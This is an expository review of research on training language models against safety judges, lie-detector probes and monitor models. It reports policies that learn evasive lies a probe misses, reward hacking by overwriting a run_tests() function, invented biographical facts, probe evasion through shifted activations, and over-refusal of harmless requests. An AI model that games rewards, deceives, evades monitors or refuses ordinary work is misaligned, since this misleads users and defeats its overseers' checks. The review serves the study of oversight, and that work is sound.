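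General language models also share errors with Jev. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three of them grade essays, dialogues and other texts on which Jev had made its most confident errors. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

Several judges voting together may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

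n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, ρ was 0.60 for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models. The panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, less often than its average member was.

Some shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. Where Jev and another model both contradicted a dataset's label, Li checked the case with a third model, which agreed with the label only 12.7 per cent of the time. These cases came from many kinds of task, and the third model may have shared the errors of the other two, but the result is a reason for caution about any count of shared misses.

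### Share and amount during training

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Two in five training prompts were harmful, and on these the basic reward was 1 − p. The rest were borderline or ordinary requests, on which the reward was higher when Jev assigned a lower probability that the response was a refusal. Refusing everything would therefore have lowered the policy's reward on most prompts.

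Two reference judges, which had no part in the reward, measured the harm. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, show why a developer needs such a separate check. They repeatedly trained a small model on corrections of the mathematical answers that a judge had rejected. The error rate among answers delivered to users stayed at about 3 per cent according to that judge, but the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent.

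The main reference was Qwen3Guard, which labels responses safe, controversial or unsafe. Lee and colleagues counted only "unsafe" responses as harmful. By that rule, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the classifier an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 77.3 per cent on WildGuardTest and 64.2 per cent on responses from Safe RLHF, so it makes many errors itself. The second reference was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

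The researchers calculated two figures from the same count of confident misses:

share = confident misses / responses to harmful prompts that the reference calls harmful

amount = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

The amount is therefore the rate of harm multiplied by the share. In the main Llama run, the rate of harm fell from 10.3 per cent in the first 50 steps to 3.0 per cent in the second half of training. The share rose from 14.3 to 18.1 per cent, and the amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent. The policy was producing only about a third as many confident misses, even though the rising share alone would have looked like exploitation.

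A run passes the third stage if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the amount is below zero. If the interval is above zero, the run counts as exploitation. If it includes zero, people have to check.

The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, including four that also rewarded helpfulness. Seven of the 11 runs passed outright. The share rose in nine of them. It also rose in the middle column of the invented example, where training removed the harm the judge could catch and left most of the rest. With gpt-oss-120b as the reference, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

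WildGuard did less well as the reward. In one run, the rate of harm measured by Qwen3Guard fell from 8.8 to 0.4 per cent and the amount hardly changed, but the amount measured by gpt-oss-120b more than doubled, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent. Most of the responses behind that rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a team relying on it alone would have missed the problem. The rise was statistically significant in one of two runs, and nobody checked these responses by hand.

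### The same judge with a yes-or-no reward

In two more Llama runs, Lee and colleagues kept Jev as the judge but gave a reward of 1 when p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Confidently passed harm rose significantly in both runs, from 2.41 to 3.93 per cent in one and from 2.00 to 3.74 per cent in the other. Yet the overall rate of harm fell in both. The models gave harmful answers to about 17 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a public safety test, down from 28.7 per cent before training, so a team that looked only at HarmBench would have accepted this reward.

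A yes-or-no reward gives the policy fewer chances to learn than a probability reward. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses received the same score in 92 per cent of the groups for harmful prompts, so those groups did not change the policy. With the probability reward, this happened in 70 to 75 per cent of groups. Each step had about 13 harmful prompts, so the policy learned from roughly one of them per step with the yes-or-no reward and three or four with the probability reward. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a right-or-wrong reward with groups of four stayed at zero for several hundred steps.

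When rewards within a group did differ, the yes-or-no reward varied much more than the probability. Early in training, its standard deviation within a group was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the probability. Lee and colleagues describe the yes-or-no signal as oversized, but GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the larger differences would not produce larger updates on their own.

The treatment of confident misses may matter more. Suppose Jev gives a refusal a p of 0.01, a confident miss 0.05 and an obviously harmful answer 0.95. The table shows each response's GRPO advantage.

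| Group of eight | Response | Probability reward | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 refusals, 1 confident miss | Refusal | +0.35 | 0 |
| | Confident miss | −2.47 | 0 |
| 6 refusals, 1 confident miss, 1 obvious harm | Refusal | +0.37 | +0.35 |
| | Confident miss | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| | Obvious harm | −2.47 | −2.47 |

In the first group, the probability reward strongly discourages the confident miss because of a difference of only 0.04, while the yes-or-no reward has no effect. In the second, the yes-or-no reward encourages the miss as much as a refusal. Training on the other prompts discourages refusals, which may shift the policy towards answers that comply just carefully enough to pass.

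This advantage of the probability reward depends on Jev giving a miss a slightly higher p than a refusal. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so a harmful answer with a p of 0.01 would earn the same reward as a refusal. A graded reward also isn't always harder to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned a graded reward for words its answer shared with the correct one, and learned to flood its tools with calls.

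The evidence against yes-or-no rewards comes mostly from one model. When gpt-4o-mini supplied yes-or-no verdicts on harmful prompts, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but no change was significant. Lee and colleagues did not try Jev's yes-or-no reward on Qwen. On Llama, the increase was largest for medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points, but the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and results from gpt-oss-120b did not confirm it.

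### Safety, refusals and helpfulness

The table gives the Llama results at the end of training, with a slash separating the two runs of each kind. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look dangerous. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's on ordinary requests.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Preferred to original |
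|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0 / 15.3% | 25.6 / 15.7% | 22.7 / 34.1% |
| Jev, yes or no | 16.3 / 16.7% | 9.0 / 24.0% | 27.5 / 33.9% |
| Jev's probability, with delegate | 2.3 / 9.7% | 49.7 / 39.3% | 17.0 / 26.2% |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness elsewhere | 1.7 / 3.3% | 42.8 / 22.9% | 59.4 / 53.2% |

The probability reward made Llama safer but less helpful, and its average answer to ordinary requests shrank from 444 tokens (word pieces) to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. To counter this, Lee and colleagues had Jev also rate the helpfulness of answers to borderline and ordinary prompts from 0 to 4, and added a quarter of that rating to the reward for those prompts. Harmful answers on HarmBench then fell to at most 3.3 per cent, and Llama's answers got higher preference scores than the original model's, though no person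 checked those scores.

The side effects were worse for Qwen. The probability reward cut its harmful answers on HarmBench from 24.0 per cent to about 5 per cent, but raised its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 17.9 per cent to 47.8 per cent in one run and 76.9 per cent in the other. Adding helpfulness to the reward did not reliably fix this. The two runs ended with refusal rates of 70.2 and 26.6 per cent, and both models remained less helpful than the original.

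Delegation helped little. In the human audit, gpt-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses that Jev was uncertain about, but it also flagged 58 per cent of the harmless ones as harmful. Llama's over-refusal rose in both delegated runs, and its safety did not clearly improve.

Two runs per reward are too few to establish small differences, especially as results varied so much within a run. One Llama run with the plain probability reward gave harmful answers to 1.3 per cent of HarmBench requests at step 200 and 15.3 per cent at step 300. One run with the helpfulness reward fell from 11.0 to 1.7 per cent over the same steps, so its final score depends partly on when training stopped. The researchers also trained only small sets of added weights, on models no larger than 8 billion parameters.

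### What people found

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The two people judged 8 of these 60 harmful (13.3 per cent), and 2 of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe (11.1 per cent). Qwen3Guard therefore overstated the number of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed by a factor of seven to nine. If it overstated the number by the same factor at the start of training, the measured percentage falls would still be accurate, but the sample included no early responses, so this is untested.

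Reference judges also miss some harm. Among responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labelled safe, people found about 0.1 per cent harmful. Nearly all responses were in this group, so even that low rate could add up to roughly as many confident misses as the ones Qwen3Guard correctly identified. Each estimate is very rough because it rests on two harmful responses.

Jev confidently passed 10 responses whose final human label was "harmful". The delegate, gpt-4o-mini, caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and no others.

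These ten are weak evidence that frontier models share Jev's errors, because the two people often disagreed. Their Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 over the whole sample. None of the ten was labeled harmful by both people. When they disagreed, one designated person's label was used, so the frontier models mostly agreed with one of the two people. Lee and colleagues suggest that the confident misses are borderline cases that people also find unclear. Nobody audited the yes-or-no runs, where confident misses grew and might have been more serious.

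### When the vendor changes the judge

TypeSafe replaced Jev 1.13.0 with version 1.14.0 during the study, which let Lee and colleagues test their rules for changing judges. After a version update, they repeat the tests on labelled responses, check that the old threshold still gives 95 per cent accuracy, and train again with the new version. Switching to a different judge requires all four stages. WildGuard, for example, needed a threshold of 0.99.

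Rescoring all 4,324 labelled items cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3 per cent of verdicts, depending on the dataset. On WildGuardTest, the new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30 and again no confident false alarms. Verdicts above the old threshold were 97.3 per cent accurate, so the researchers kept that threshold. Choosing a new one by the original rule would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration responses. The gate would then have accepted less certain verdicts although the judge had barely changed.

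The training results are less informative about the update because every Llama run that used Jev had version 1.13.0 as its judge and every Qwen run had 1.14.0. A difference between the models, such as Qwen's greater over-refusal, could therefore come from either the policy or the judge. Repeating the two main Llama runs with the new version would have taken about 12 hours on one GPU and cost about $4 in judge calls.

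## A lie detector used to label training data

Lee and colleagues ran Jev on every response during training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector only before training, to help label the data. Some of their policies still learned to lie in over 85 per cent of answers, nearly always without triggering the detector, while others lied less often than the model they started from.

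The reason to label training data with a lie detector is that careful review is expensive. Cundy estimates in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that checking one coding agent's transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars. A reviewer with less time may prefer the lie, since a false claim to have solved a problem looks better than an admission of failure. A lie detector could direct the expensive reviewers to the answers most likely to need them.

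Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 invented conversations. In each, an assistant has some background facts, including one it has a reason to hide, and a user asks a question that touches on that fact. Each conversation comes with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

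The detector was an activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model. The researchers trained it on 5 per cent of the conversations, with correct labels. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of truthful answers, it caught about 91 per cent of lies. Catching more than 99 per cent required a threshold that flagged over 10 per cent of truthful answers.

The researchers then labelled the other conversations by formula, without human reviewers. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The formula picked the winner of each pair at random, and the lie won with probability

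exp(lie's score) / (exp(lie's score) + exp(truth's score))

This is 73 per cent for an undetected lie and 12 per cent for a detected one. Cundy and Gleave print 5 per cent for a detected lie, but their formula gives 12. A reward model learned from the winners and losers, and GRPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores.

### What a lie is worth on average

If the probe detects a share t of lies, the average score of a lie is

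2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer always scores 1, so lying and telling the truth score equally well on average when a third of lies are caught (t = 1/3). Above that rate, lying should score worse. The method is attractive because it can catch more lies with the same number of expensive reviews. Suppose one in ten of 120,000 answers is a lie and the developers can afford 18,000 reviews. If they check answers at random, they catch 15 per cent of the lies, and a lie scores 1.55 on average. In an example from Cundy and Gleave, the same number of reviews is enough to train a probe and check every answer it flags. The probe catches 80 per cent of lies, so a lie scores −0.4 on average.

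The policies' behaviour did not match this calculation. Those trained with GRPO became mostly deceptive when the detection rate was below about 70 per cent, although this threshold varied between roughly 60 and 75 per cent across experiments. The table shows three policies tested on the same 100 prompts. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a reward model.

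| Training | Detection rate | Average value of a lie | Pairs won by the lie | Lies told by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

In the first row, lies were worth far less than the truth on average and lost most of their comparisons, yet the policy lied almost every time.

### Why the average is the wrong figure

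The formula 2 − 3t assumes that the policy's lies are like those in the dataset, but training can make some kinds of lie more common than others. Suppose three quarters of the lies in a dataset are blunt and the rest are evasive, and the probe catches 92 per cent of the blunt lies and 4 per cent of the evasive ones. The overall detection rate is then 70 per cent, and the average lie is worth −0.1. But a blunt lie is worth −0.76 and an evasive lie is worth 1.88, nearly twice as much as the truth, so a policy that learns to tell only evasive lies does better than an honest one.

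The break-even point of one third is correct, but it applies to each kind of lie separately. If the policy can produce one kind that the probe catches less than a third of the time, the labels favour lying, whatever the overall detection rate.

This makes the honest policies harder to explain than the deceptive ones, because some lies went undetected even at 95 per cent detection. The policies were probably honest because they never trained directly on the probe's verdicts. They trained against a reward model, which had to learn from the labels which lies the probe missed. Of the 58,500 preference pairs, about 17,500 included an undetected lie at 70 per cent detection, but only about 2,900 did at 95 per cent.

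Cundy and Gleave measured this with a second reward model, trained on the responses' scores instead of on which response won. It recognised about 70 per cent of the lies the probe missed when the probe's detection rate was 60 per cent, only 35 per cent when the rate was 88 per cent, and almost none when it was near 100 per cent. Policies trained with this model were deceptive up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary reward model. The better reward model made the policies less honest because it had learned more about the probe's mistakes.

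Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the full explanation. As detection fell from 88 to 70 per cent, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from 35 to 55 per cent, while the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25 to 90 per cent. But a sudden jump is plausible because this reward model scores a lie above the truth only when it gives the lie more than a two-thirds probability of being undetected. A small gain in accuracy could push one common kind of lie over that threshold, and GRPO would then make it much more common.

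### The KL penalty

The second factor was the weight β of the KL penalty. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, policies trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers, and deception fell steadily as β rose. When it caught about 90 per cent, β mattered much less, probably because the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to reward them.

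The rule from the drawer-opening experiments, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), shows how strong this effect can be. If the reward model has learned the labels perfectly, an undetected lie scores 1 point more than the truth. The odds of lying then rise by a factor of 7.4 with β at 0.5, and by a factor of 22,000 with β at 0.1. If the reference model told undetected lies 5 per cent of the time and was otherwise truthful, the best policy would tell them 28 per cent of the time at the higher β and practically always at the lower one. Real training usually stops well before it reaches the best policy.

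A very low β at least has effects that any reader would notice. At 0.001, every answer followed the same template. At the default of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, but 93 per cent of them were lies when the detection rate was 57 per cent.

The penalty also helps only to the extent that the reference model is honest. Here the reference was a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on the winning answers, some of which were lies. A follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, reports how often an 8-billion-parameter model deceived at each stage of training. At 70 per cent detection, the original model gave deceptive answers to 30 per cent of test prompts, the reference model to 47 per cent and the final policy to 74 per cent. More than a third of the increase happened before reinforcement learning began.

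### Fixed answers or the policy's own

GRPO is on-policy, meaning the policy learns from answers it has just written. DPO is off-policy and learns from a fixed set of answers, in this case the labelled pairs. DPO policies lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates, and their deception rose gradually as detection got worse. Changing β did not significantly affect them.

Both methods started with the same labelled pairs, so the difference comes from how each method used the pairs. If one of GRPO's eight sampled answers is a lie that the reward model scores highly and the rest are truthful, the next update strongly favours that lie and whatever wording earned the high score. DPO has only one truthful and one deceptive answer to each prompt. It can learn that lies are preferred more often when detection is poor, but it has little information about which features of a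 lie led to it being preferred.

A policy that simply lied as often as lies won their comparisons would lie

0.73 − 0.61t

of the time, or about 24 per cent at a detection rate of 80 per cent. The DPO policies were much closer to this line than the GRPO policies were. They seem to have copied the overall preference for lies without learning to evade the probe.

Cundy and Gleave recommend off-policy training where possible. But on-policy methods usually produce better models, and the exploration that helps a policy find lies that evade the detector also helps it find good answers. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms found that DPO can lead to over-optimization too.

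### How the evasive answers scored

The probe's detection rate of about 80 per cent corresponded to a threshold of 0.999, so an answer it rated 99 per cent likely to be a lie still counted as undetected. A policy could therefore escape detection by slightly lowering the probe's score for its lies, even if the probe still rated them as very likely to be lies.

The scores of the policy trained at 57 per cent detection fit this. Almost all of its answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored much higher than truthful answers to the same prompts. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but would also have raised more false alarms. By contrast, the answers of the GRPO policy trained at 95 per cent detection scored very similarly to truthful answers, as expected if the policy was mostly honest.

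Lowering the threshold works less well on half-truths. Cundy and Gleave give three answers that one evasive policy wrote to the same question. A direct lie scored 0.12, a more evasive one 0.0006, and an answer that admitted part of the truth 0.000002. The truthful answer in the dataset scored 0.00000002. A threshold could in principle separate all three from the truthful answer, but one low enough to catch the half-truth would probably flag many honest answers to other questions.

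The lower threshold is also useful only for auditing. If the developers used it to relabel the data and trained again, the policy could learn to score below that threshold too. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping some monitoring separate from the labels.

A lower threshold would do more harm for the DPO policy. Its scores were also raised, but 85 per cent of the answers were truthful, so most of the extra flags would be false alarms.

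### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model. When the detector caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 per cent for the smallest model to 14 per cent for the largest. They counted a lie as undetected if it scored below a fixed threshold of 0.999, so the stricter detector used for labelling might have caught some of these lies.

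Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the reference models, which lied less at larger sizes. The KL penalty then kept the policies close to a more honest starting point. The larger reward models were no worse at learning the probe's mistakes. At detection rates up to 80 per cent, they favoured undetected lies more strongly than small ones did.

False alarms were the main practical problem. A flagged truthful answer keeps its score of 1, so a false alarm does not affect the labels, but it does use up an expensive review. Developers therefore save little by using a probe that flags half of all honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that at 90 per cent detection, a probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3 per cent of truthful Llama answers and 1.9 per cent of truthful Qwen answers. Probes trained on other sets of true and false statements flagged 3.7 to 14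 per cent for Llama and 43 to 67 per cent for Qwen.

Cundy and Gleave calculate that giving every flagged answer a score of −1, instead of reviewing it, would save 48,600 expensive reviews at 80 per cent detection. One of their policies trained this way lied much more often at 95 per cent detection, perhaps because the penalized honest answers gave the reward model extra information about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this effect, even when the probe wrongly flagged about half of truthful answers.

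### Honesty or evasion

In the method's favour, it produced honest policies even though the labels always rewarded undetected lies. The original 8-billion-parameter model lied in about 22 per cent of its answers, compared with 8 per cent for the GRPO policy trained at 95 per cent detection. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from using probes on a frozen model directly as the reward, to train a model to correct its own false claims. The full system reduced false claims by 58 per cent, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest depended on probes that kept running and prompted corrections.

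The argument against this method is that the best policy under these labels still lies whenever it can do so undetected. The honest policies stayed honest because the reward model had not learned which lies the probe missed, and because the KL penalty kept them close to an honest model. Neither condition is guaranteed to last. At 99 per cent detection, 58,500 pairs include fewer than 600 undetected lies, but a dataset 30 times as large would include as many as were left in this one by the probe that detected 70 per cent. Nobody has tested a dataset of that size. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that such a strong penalty is practical for leading developers, who train reasoning models with ever smaller ones. Cundy calls the method potentially powerful but risky, which seems fair.

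In the original study, GPT-4o decided which answers were deceptive, but its instructions led it to miss many lies of omission. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared those instructions with stricter ones on 200 answers from a policy trained at 70 per cent detection. GPT-4o judged 57.5 per cent of the answers deceptive under the old instructions and 74 per cent under the new ones. A person who labelled the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the newer verdict on 28. The original study may therefore have understated how often its policies, particularly the evasive ones, misled users.

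The setting was also artificial. Both studies replaced the reviewers with a fixed formula. Every comparison was between a lie and a truthful answer, whereas real reviewers mostly compare two honest answers of different quality. Both studies trained their policies only on DolusChat, whose conversations always contain the facts needed to expose the lie.

The probe read the original model's activations as that model processed each answer, not the policy's activations. The policy could therefore evade the probe only by changing its words. If the probe had read the policy's activations during training, the policy could also have evaded it by changing those activations. To check whether this choice had affected their results, Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained the probe on the finished policies' activations, and the rates of undetected deception hardly changed.

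A harder problem is that most of the lies used to train and test the probes were written on instruction. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had the models write their own answers, most of the deceptive ones came from prompts that told the model to deceive, but some were spontaneous. The probe separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9 per cent of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. By the formula 2 − 3t, such lies would be worth 1.73 and 1.94 on average, so the labels would favour them over the truth even if the policy never learned to evade detection. Many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so borderline labels may explain part of the gap in detection rates.

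## Penalties for cheating given by a probe or a judge model

Cundy and Gleave ran their lie detector before training and on a fixed copy of the model, so a policy could evade it only by changing its words. Wong and colleagues ran their judges on every response during training and applied their probes to the policy's own activations. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three settings, each with a flaw that let the policy earn reward without doing the task.

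In the coding setting, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, and a policy could replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name. In the medical setting, many patients suggested a diagnosis, and half the suggestions were wrong. An answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing only with the patient. In the biography setting, the reward weighted the number of factual claims twice as heavily as their accuracy. The policy learned to invent dates, names and awards. The average number of claims per paragraph rose from four or five to more than 14, and the share of claims that a fact-checking model could confirm fell from 23 to 11 per cent.

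The researchers did most of their tests in the coding setting, with ten runs for each variant. They counted a run as cheating if cheats outnumbered correct programs, or if the rate of correct programs fell below half its original level. One judge was a probe trained on general examples of lying, flattery and deliberate underperformance. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, whose instructions described reward hacking and the testing procedure but not the flaw. A flagged program lost 3 points.

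### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Most coding runs still ended in cheating with either judge. Policies trained against the probe even solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

Wong and colleagues then tried simulated "unhackable" judges, which used the correct labels with 10 or 30 per cent flipped at random. This made them 90 and 70 per cent accurate, compared with 86 per cent for the language model and 76 per cent for the probe before training. Both simulated judges matched or beat both real ones at preventing cheating and at preserving programming ability, because the real judges' errors had patterns that the policies could exploit and the random errors had none.

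Average rewards also help explain why the 90 per cent judge worked. Nine cheats in ten lose the 3 points and keep 0.5, and the tenth earns 3.5. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 per cent of the time at the stage when cheating usually spreads, and the judge wrongly penalizes one attempt in ten:

cheating: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

trying: 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The table repeats this calculation for the other judges, using their error rates before training.

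| Judge | Cheats caught | False alarms | Reward for cheating | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Cheating already earned at least as much reward as trying against both real judges before the policy had adapted to them, so their failure alone doesn't show that the policies learned to evade them. Comparing the probe with the 70 per cent judge, whose errors were random, gives better evidence that patterns in a judge's errors matter. Cheating earned about 0.7 points more than trying against either of them, so average rewards can't explain why the 70 per cent judge did at least as well as the probe.

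They also hide differences between problems. If the policy solves a share s of its problems, trying earns more reward than cheating only when the simulated judge's accuracy is above 1 − s/2. This threshold is 82.5 per cent when s is 35 per cent, but 90 per cent at the starting rate of 20 per cent. On a problem that the policy never solves, cheating earns more reward unless the judge is perfect. Under GRPO, the policy can learn to cheat from such problems even when trying earns more reward on average.

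This happened in an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025). One of three runs with a 90 per cent judge learned to cheat. Cheats earned 0.8 on average, and most wrong programs earned 0.5. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for cheats to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from wrongly flagged programs.

Random and patterned errors also affect training differently when the judge checks correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. But a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped. Egashira and colleagues compared an arithmetic checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only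 one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but training against it gave worse final results, probably because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Changed words, then changed activations

Wong and colleagues passed each response through both the original model and the trained policy to find out whether the policy evaded the probe through its words or its activations. If the probe misses a cheat on the original model's activations, the text is responsible. Any further change in the probe's score comes from the policy's new activations.

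In the runs with a probe penalty, cheating first spread by way of programs whose text the probe misclassified. The activations shifted later, after cheating had become the main behaviour. By the end, this shift had lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing only the finished policy would have revealed both kinds of evasion but not their order.

The probe's score reached the policy only as a penalty, and no gradient passed through the probe. The penalty still shifted the activations, because the same weights produce both the words and the activations. The shift was mostly in the layer the probe read and a nearby one. Probes on more distant layers lost almost no sensitivity, so a probe kept out of the reward and placed on a different layer might keep working longer.

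A language-model judge reads only the text. When its penalty was used in training, the share of cheats followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge was slightly less accurate on programs with these additions, despite a warning in its instructions that comments and explanations might be misleading. But the correlations were only about −0.03, so the additions explain little of the evasion.

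A larger change was in the comments the policy wrote. Without a judge, 42 per cent of cheats included a comment describing the code as incomplete, broken or inefficient. The judge caught these cheats more often than others, and under its penalty the share fell to 6 per cent.

### Judges that the policy never trained against

Qwen3 235B's accuracy as a judge fell by 43 per cent in the first three runs against it. Wong and colleagues then gave the same responses to three judges that were not used in training. Accuracy fell by 34 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 30 per cent for GLM 5.1. A reference judge can therefore become unreliable even if its scores never enter the reward.

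Some of these losses may have another cause. A judge that is better at recognizing honest programs than cheats becomes less accurate as cheats replace honest programs, even if the cheats are of a familiar kind. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 each caught only 67 per cent of cheats before training, so this could account for much of their decline. It can't account for much of the decline in the other two, because Kimi K2.5 caught 87 per cent of cheats before training and DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 84 per cent. All four judges had the same instructions, so the wording may be partly responsible for their shared weakness. Wong and colleagues also suggest that stronger judges might not have it.

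### How strong the penalty should be

The researchers varied the size of the penalty and the threshold for a flag. They measured a judge's influence as its average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Greater influence was correlated with less cheating (−0.65) but also, more weakly, with a larger shift in activations away from the probe (0.24).

With small or rare penalties, the policies cheated despite the occasional penalty, so they had no need to evade the judge. In a test before training, the strictest probe threshold caught only 13 per cent of cheats. The loosest caught 88 per cent but also flagged 40 per cent of honest programs. The researchers had set the loosest threshold to flag 10 per cent of honest examples in the probe's own data, which contained no programs from this task.

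A strong penalty can make a probe worse at detecting cheating even when training appears to succeed, as one run with the loosest threshold shows. The probe flagged about 60 per cent of responses at the start, all of them false alarms. By the end it flagged almost nothing, and the policy had never cheated. But the policy's activations had shifted, and the probe now caught only 48 per cent of a set of known cheats, down from 89 per cent before training. It would have missed about half of any later cheating.

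### Graded penalties, fixed penalties and dropped responses

A fixed penalty applies in full whenever the judge's score crosses a threshold. A graded penalty is proportional to the score, so almost every response receives some penalty, and even a small reduction in the score lowers it. Graded penalties suppressed cheating more effectively, but when the maximum penalty was doubled to 6 points, 40 per cent of the runs against the probe ended up producing useless answers.

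A correct program that the probe scores at 0.5 earns 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, the same as a program that makes no attempt at the problem but compiles and gets a probe score of 0. One policy learned to submit programs that just returned their input. In the runs that collapsed against a probe, the activations had shifted by 0.62 on average, far more than in ordinary cheating runs. Overall, collapse occurred in only 12 of 670 runs.

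Dropping flagged responses is gentler than penalizing them, because the policy gets no reward for moving away from what the probe detects. With the probe, dropping responses completely prevented the shift in activations, but some policies still learned to cheat by writing programs whose text the probe misclassified. With the language-model judge, dropping responses did not help.

Even perfect labels did not make this method reliable. When the researchers removed every true cheat from the training data, the policy still learned to cheat in 4 of 10 runs. They had counted a program as a cheat only if it replaced the tests and was also wrong. Programs that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the data with full reward, so the policy kept learning to replace the tests.

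*Steering RL Training* also found that penalizing flagged responses prevented cheating more often than dropping them, although dropping them did less harm to programming ability when the judge was inaccurate. In one run, the judge flagged more than half of the responses. The few that remained after these were dropped had a large effect on each update. Some of them were cheats, and cheating soon became the dominant behavior.

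*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in an arithmetic game where the policy could open a forbidden file containing the target number. Dropping the responses that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated the behaviour.

### Probes trained on the cheat itself

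Probes did much better on the earlier benchmark. All three runs with a probe penalty ended without cheating, although the probe was only 80 per cent accurate during training. But those runs lasted 200 steps, half as long as the later ones, and three successes are weak evidence. A method that fails in 30 per cent of runs would still succeed three times in a row about a third of the time.

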